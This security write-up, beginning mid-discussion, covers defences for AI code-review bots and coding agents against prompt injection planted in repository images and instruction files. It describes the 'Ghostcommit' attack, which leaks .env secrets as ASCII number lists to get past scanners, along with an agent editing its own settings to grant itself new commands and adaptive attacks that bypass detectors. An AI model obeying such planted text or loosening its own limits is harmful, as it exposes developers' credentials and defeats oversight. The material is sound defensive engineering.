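If any changed file matches the rule, CodeRabbit withholds approval from the entire pull request. Renaming a file does not avoid the rule, because it checks both the old and new names. The rule also limits the commands people use to request approval, which is important because authors can run those commands on their own pull requests by default.

CodeRabbit doesn't explain whether it checks the patterns against every changed file or only the files left after its exclusions, so a team should test the rule with a harmless image. A contributor who can change CodeRabbit's settings file could delete the rule, unless administrators have made CodeRabbit read its settings from a fixed branch. Similarly, GitHub lets administrators restrict Copilot's approvals to certain paths.

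The main drawback is extra work for people. A documentation team that adds screenshots every day would lose most of the benefit of automatic approval. Lock files would cause the same problem for any project that updates its packages often, so they are better left to a script that checks download addresses. Hyrax's *Ghostcommit and HalluSquatting* (2026) recommends adding a check for new packages registered in the past 90 days under names similar to those of popular packages.

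Even a complete coverage report can't show that the model analysed the files correctly. Cloudflare's models missed malicious code in very large files that fit in their context windows, and a coverage report would have marked those files as read.

### Human approval for instruction files

Instruction files deserve stricter controls than most files in a repository because they influence every later session. GitHub lets projects assign owners to particular paths in a file called CODEOWNERS and require an owner's approval before merging changes to those paths. GitHub reads this file from the base branch, so removing an owner in a pull request doesn't change whose approval that pull request requires.

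The list of protected paths has to cover everything the team's agents load. For the agents described earlier, that includes AGENTS.md, AGENTS.override.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md in every folder, the rules folders for Cursor and Claude Code, and Copilot's instruction files. The list should also include CODEOWNERS and the review bot's settings. The team needs to update the list when it adopts a new agent.

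This protects the reviewer as well as the coding agent. CodeRabbit automatically uses files such as AGENTS.md as coding guidelines, so one approved file may guide both programs.

Protecting only the instruction file would leave Ghostcommit's image unprotected. A contributor could submit a harmless diagram and a sentence in AGENTS.md that refers to it, wait for the owner to approve both, and replace the diagram with a malicious one a month later. The second pull request would not change AGENTS.md, so it would not need the owner's approval.

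To prevent this, a script can collect every path and import that the instruction files mention, including those in imported files, and require an owner's approval for any change to the files it finds. It has to run on every pull request and check both the existing instruction files and the proposed ones. A script can find an explicit path easily but may miss a vague reference such as "follow the diagrams in the documentation folder". The team can forbid such references or protect the whole folder.

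The review bot can help without opening the image. CodeRabbit lets teams write extra review instructions for particular paths, so a team could tell the bot to flag any sentence in AGENTS.md that directs an agent to a file the bot skips. That instruction would have drawn attention to the reference in Ghostcommit, which the bots received but passed.

Requiring an owner to approve changes to instruction files adds little work, because most projects rarely change them. A quick glance adds no protection, so the owner needs to check what the agent will receive, reading the raw text instead of the rendered page and viewing any picture at the size the model gets. The rule also doesn't cover a README or log that an agent opens without any reference to it, or a review job that loads a proposed instruction file before anybody has approved it.

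### Limiting agents to reviewed content

An agent's harness could refuse to open any file that no reviewer had received in decoded form. The review system would keep a list of hashes, one for each version of a file that a person or bot had read. Before passing a file to the model, the harness would compute the file's hash and check whether it was on the list. In the date-format example, the hash of settings.png would not be on the list, so the agent would write the help page without the screenshot or ask the developer to look at it first. Changing even one byte of a reviewed file would change its hash, so the harness would refuse the new version.

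A team would probably have to build this itself, but Git has a rougher tool called sparse checkout, which places only selected files in a working folder. CodeRabbit uses it to apply a team's path filters. The team could create its agents' working folders with the same patterns, so the agents never receive the files those filters exclude.

However, agents need some of these files. A project may not build without its lock file or generated code, and an agent can't reproduce a page design from a picture it isn't allowed to see. The list of hashes also starts empty, so somebody would have to review the whole existing repository or accept it as it stands, including anything an attacker has already planted there.

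A less restrictive harness could let the agent open unreviewed files but reduce its permissions afterwards. Once the agent had opened an unreviewed picture, the harness would block access to secrets and ask the developer to confirm each command until the session ended. Security engineers call this taint tracking, because the harness treats everything that might depend on untrusted data as tainted. Ordinary work can continue, but with more interruptions, and developers who have to confirm dozens of harmless commands may start approving them without reading them.

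Neither version stops text that a reviewer read and wrongly approved. A matching hash proves that the bytes are the same, but an image can still look different to the agent than to the reviewer if the agent's software shrinks it differently. The agent may also receive text that was never in a repository file. By default, CodeRabbit's comments on particular lines include a "Prompt for Coding Agents" section, with instructions that a developer can pass to an agent. A contributor who influenced the wording of those comments might reach the agent that way.

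### Keeping secrets away from the agent

An agent can't leak a password that isn't on the machine where it runs. A team can run each agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and give it a separate copy of the project whose .env file holds only test values. Ghostcommit's instructions could still succeed there, but the attacker would decode only those test values. For tasks that need a real service, the team can issue a credential that expires within hours and gives access only to a test database.

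Blocking access to .env on a developer's computer is less reliable. A rule that applies to the agent's file-reading tool may not apply to a shell command that opens the same file. The project's program may also load .env when the tests run, and a failing test can print what it loaded. Many cloud tools also save credentials outside the project, in the user's home folder.

The agent must also be unable to change its own limits, so its settings should be stored where it can't write. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, lists a flaw, since fixed, in a coding agent called Amp. Planted text could get Amp to edit its settings file and allow itself to run new commands. He also lists several routes by which another agent, Devin, could leak secrets, including its browser, its shell and images embedded in text, so closing one route is not enough.

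The ASSET researchers also recommend monitoring agents while they run, to detect any that open a sensitive file without good reason. An agent writing a module to track tokens, as in their demonstration, has no need to read .env. The monitor would have to distinguish an agent opening the file with its own reading tool from a test loading it normally, or developers would see an alert each time they ran the tests. An alert that arrives after the agent has read the secrets could still stop the developer from publishing them.

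Logs help only if they still exist when somebody needs them. According to a checklist summarised by tl;dr sec, four code-hosting platforms by default delete their audit logs too early for most investigations. Planted text can sit in a repository for months before it has any effect, so a team may need to keep both these logs and its agents' session records for longer.

Removing secrets makes the agent somewhat less useful, because it can't investigate a fault that appears only with the real service. The agent can also still edit code, so planted guidance could lead it to drop a security check.

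### Scanning generated code for encoded data

A secret scanner could catch Ghostcommit's list of numbers by converting it back to text first. Printable ASCII characters are numbered from 32 to 126, so the scanner can decode any long list of whole numbers in roughly that range and apply its usual rules to the result.

Another defence is to look for data that seems out of place. Many scanners measure entropy, the unpredictability of a string's characters, because API keys are usually random. A long random string of letters and digits has almost 6 bits of entropy per character. A list made up of ten digits, commas and spaces can't exceed log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, so a scanner that flags only high entropy would probably miss it. Hyrax suggests instead comparing the entropy of new constants and comments with the level expected for that type of file. A list of 311 numbers would stand out in a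 date-formatting module but might look normal in a file of test data. Hyrax sells a review product that it says detects this pattern, but it gives no error rates.

A scanner on the developer's machine could be more precise because it could read the real secrets. It would encode each value in .env in several common ways and search the outgoing commit for the results. A match would almost never be accidental. The scan has to run before the developer publishes the commit.

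These scans take little compute, but an attacker can evade them by using an encoding that the scanner doesn't decode or by scattering the data across several parts of the code. NVIDIA recommends output filters as one layer of protection against instructions in images, together with monitoring of the running agent. That role is sensible because a filter that catches only the simpler encodings still catches the one in the published attack.

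### Isolating the reviewer and its analysers

A review bot needs a token to post comments, but the model that reads a stranger's text doesn't need access to it. A project can divide the work between separate environments. One downloads the proposed branch and runs the conventional analysers, without credentials or internet access. The model receives their output and the diff, and returns its comments in a fixed format. A small conventional program in a different environment checks the format and uses the token to post the comments. A relay outside the model's environment can add the API key to each request, so the model has no access to that key either.

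The environments must be separate machines or jobs, because programs in one GitHub Actions job share a virtual machine. The posting program should also neutralise any line that the code host would run as a command. Doing so would have blocked the GitLab attack on PR-Agent. CodeRabbit now runs RuboCop in a sandbox, where a malicious configuration file might still execute but there should be no valuable credentials to steal.

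Some bots have access they don't need for a review. Isbarov and colleagues note that an agent in an automated job can sometimes start other workflows, which may have permissions the agent lacks. Some bots can also draw on private code. CodeRabbit has a feature that finds related repositories for extra context, which it extended to GitLab and Bitbucket in September 2026. One mode can use private repositories as context for reviews of public ones. The feature is off by default, and a project that reviews strangers' pull requests has good reason to avoid that mode, because anyone can read the bot's comments on a public project.

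Isolation takes effort to set up and rules out tests that need a live service. The reviewer can still run code inside the sandbox and so keep the checks that made Gong and colleagues' reviewers harder to mislead.

An isolated reviewer can still be wrong about the code. If its approval counts towards a merge, an attacker who influences its verdict gets the change accepted without stealing anything. A project can withhold the power to approve from the bot, as it can any other form of access.

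### Whether to improve detection or limit access

Security researchers disagree about where most of the effort should go. Some favour better detection, to stop malicious content before it enters a project. Others expect some of it to get past any detector, so they favour limiting an agent's access so that it can do little harm if it follows that content.

Detection protects all of a project's users at once. When a maintainer blocks a malicious image, it never reaches the thousands of people who may copy an open-source library. The maintainer can't configure their computers or choose their agents. Limits on an agent also can't remove the powers it needs to do its job. A coding agent has to edit code, and if planted guidance leads it to write a vulnerability, an empty .env file offers no protection. Detection is improving. When Gong and colleagues repeated the published text attacks on GPT-5.5,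 very few succeeded.

Limiting a review bot's access matters because attackers can adapt. A detector's published score usually describes attacks its designers chose, while a real attacker can keep revising until one passes. In the study by Mitropoulos and colleagues, an attempt on a private copy of the reviewer cost under $2. *The attacker moves second* (USENIX Security 2026) states in its subtitle that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection. A model's caution can also depend on where the text appears. The Gemini models that refused an instruction in a pull request description followed it every time when it was in GEMINI.md. Keeping secrets off the machine prevents them from leaking by either route.

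For stolen credentials, the case for limiting access is stronger. Test credentials and separate environments are available now, take little effort in most projects, and work equally well against attacks nobody has thought of. They do much less against vulnerable code and misleading guidance, where the agent misuses permissions it needs. A person or program still has to detect those problems. The case for limiting access could weaken as teams give agents more responsibility, because an agent that deploys software needs real credentials, which makes the limits harder to maintain.

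Combining a detector with a limit on what the agent can access should also work better than adding another detector. On GitHub's benchmark, a second model raised the share of critical bugs caught only from 61.3% to 66.2%. If two reviewers each caught 61.3% and made independent mistakes, together they would catch about 85% (1 − 0.387²). The two models had to share one budget, which probably explains part of the difference, but some bugs are likely to be hard for both. A limit still helps when an image misleads every model in the review, because an agent can't reveal a password it doesn't have.

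The table compares how the defences handle each kind of failure. Two of them mainly affect the reviewer's verdict: loading the reviewer's rules from the base branch, and removing the contributor's description and comments before the review.

| Defence | Agent follows content the reviewer never read | Text steers the reviewer's verdict | Attacker uses the reviewer's credentials or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
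| Reading images and other skipped files | Prevents it for the formats the reviewer decodes, if the reviewer recognises the attack | No protection, and gives the attacker another place for misleading text | No protection |
| Coverage report, with approval withheld for unread files | Prevents it if a person then reads the files | No protection | No protection |
| Human approval for instruction files and their references | Prevents it if the approver sees what the agent will see | Protects the reviewer's rules once merged | No protection if the job loads the proposed files |
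| Limiting agents to reviewed content | Prevents it, apart from files that decode differently | No protection | No protection |
| Keeping secrets away from coding agents | Prevents theft of those secrets but not harmful code | No protection | No protection unless the reviewer's secrets are also removed |
| Scanning for encoded data | Catches leaks in encodings it can decode | No protection | Helps only if it also scans the bot's comments and logs |
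| Isolating the reviewer and its analysers | No protection | No protection | Prevents most theft and limits the rest |
| Loading the reviewer's rules from the base branch | No protection | Stops contributors rewriting the rules for their own review | Blocks attacks through proposed instruction files |
| Removing descriptions and comments before review | No protection | Removes much of the misleading text but also useful explanations | Blocks attacks through the removed text |
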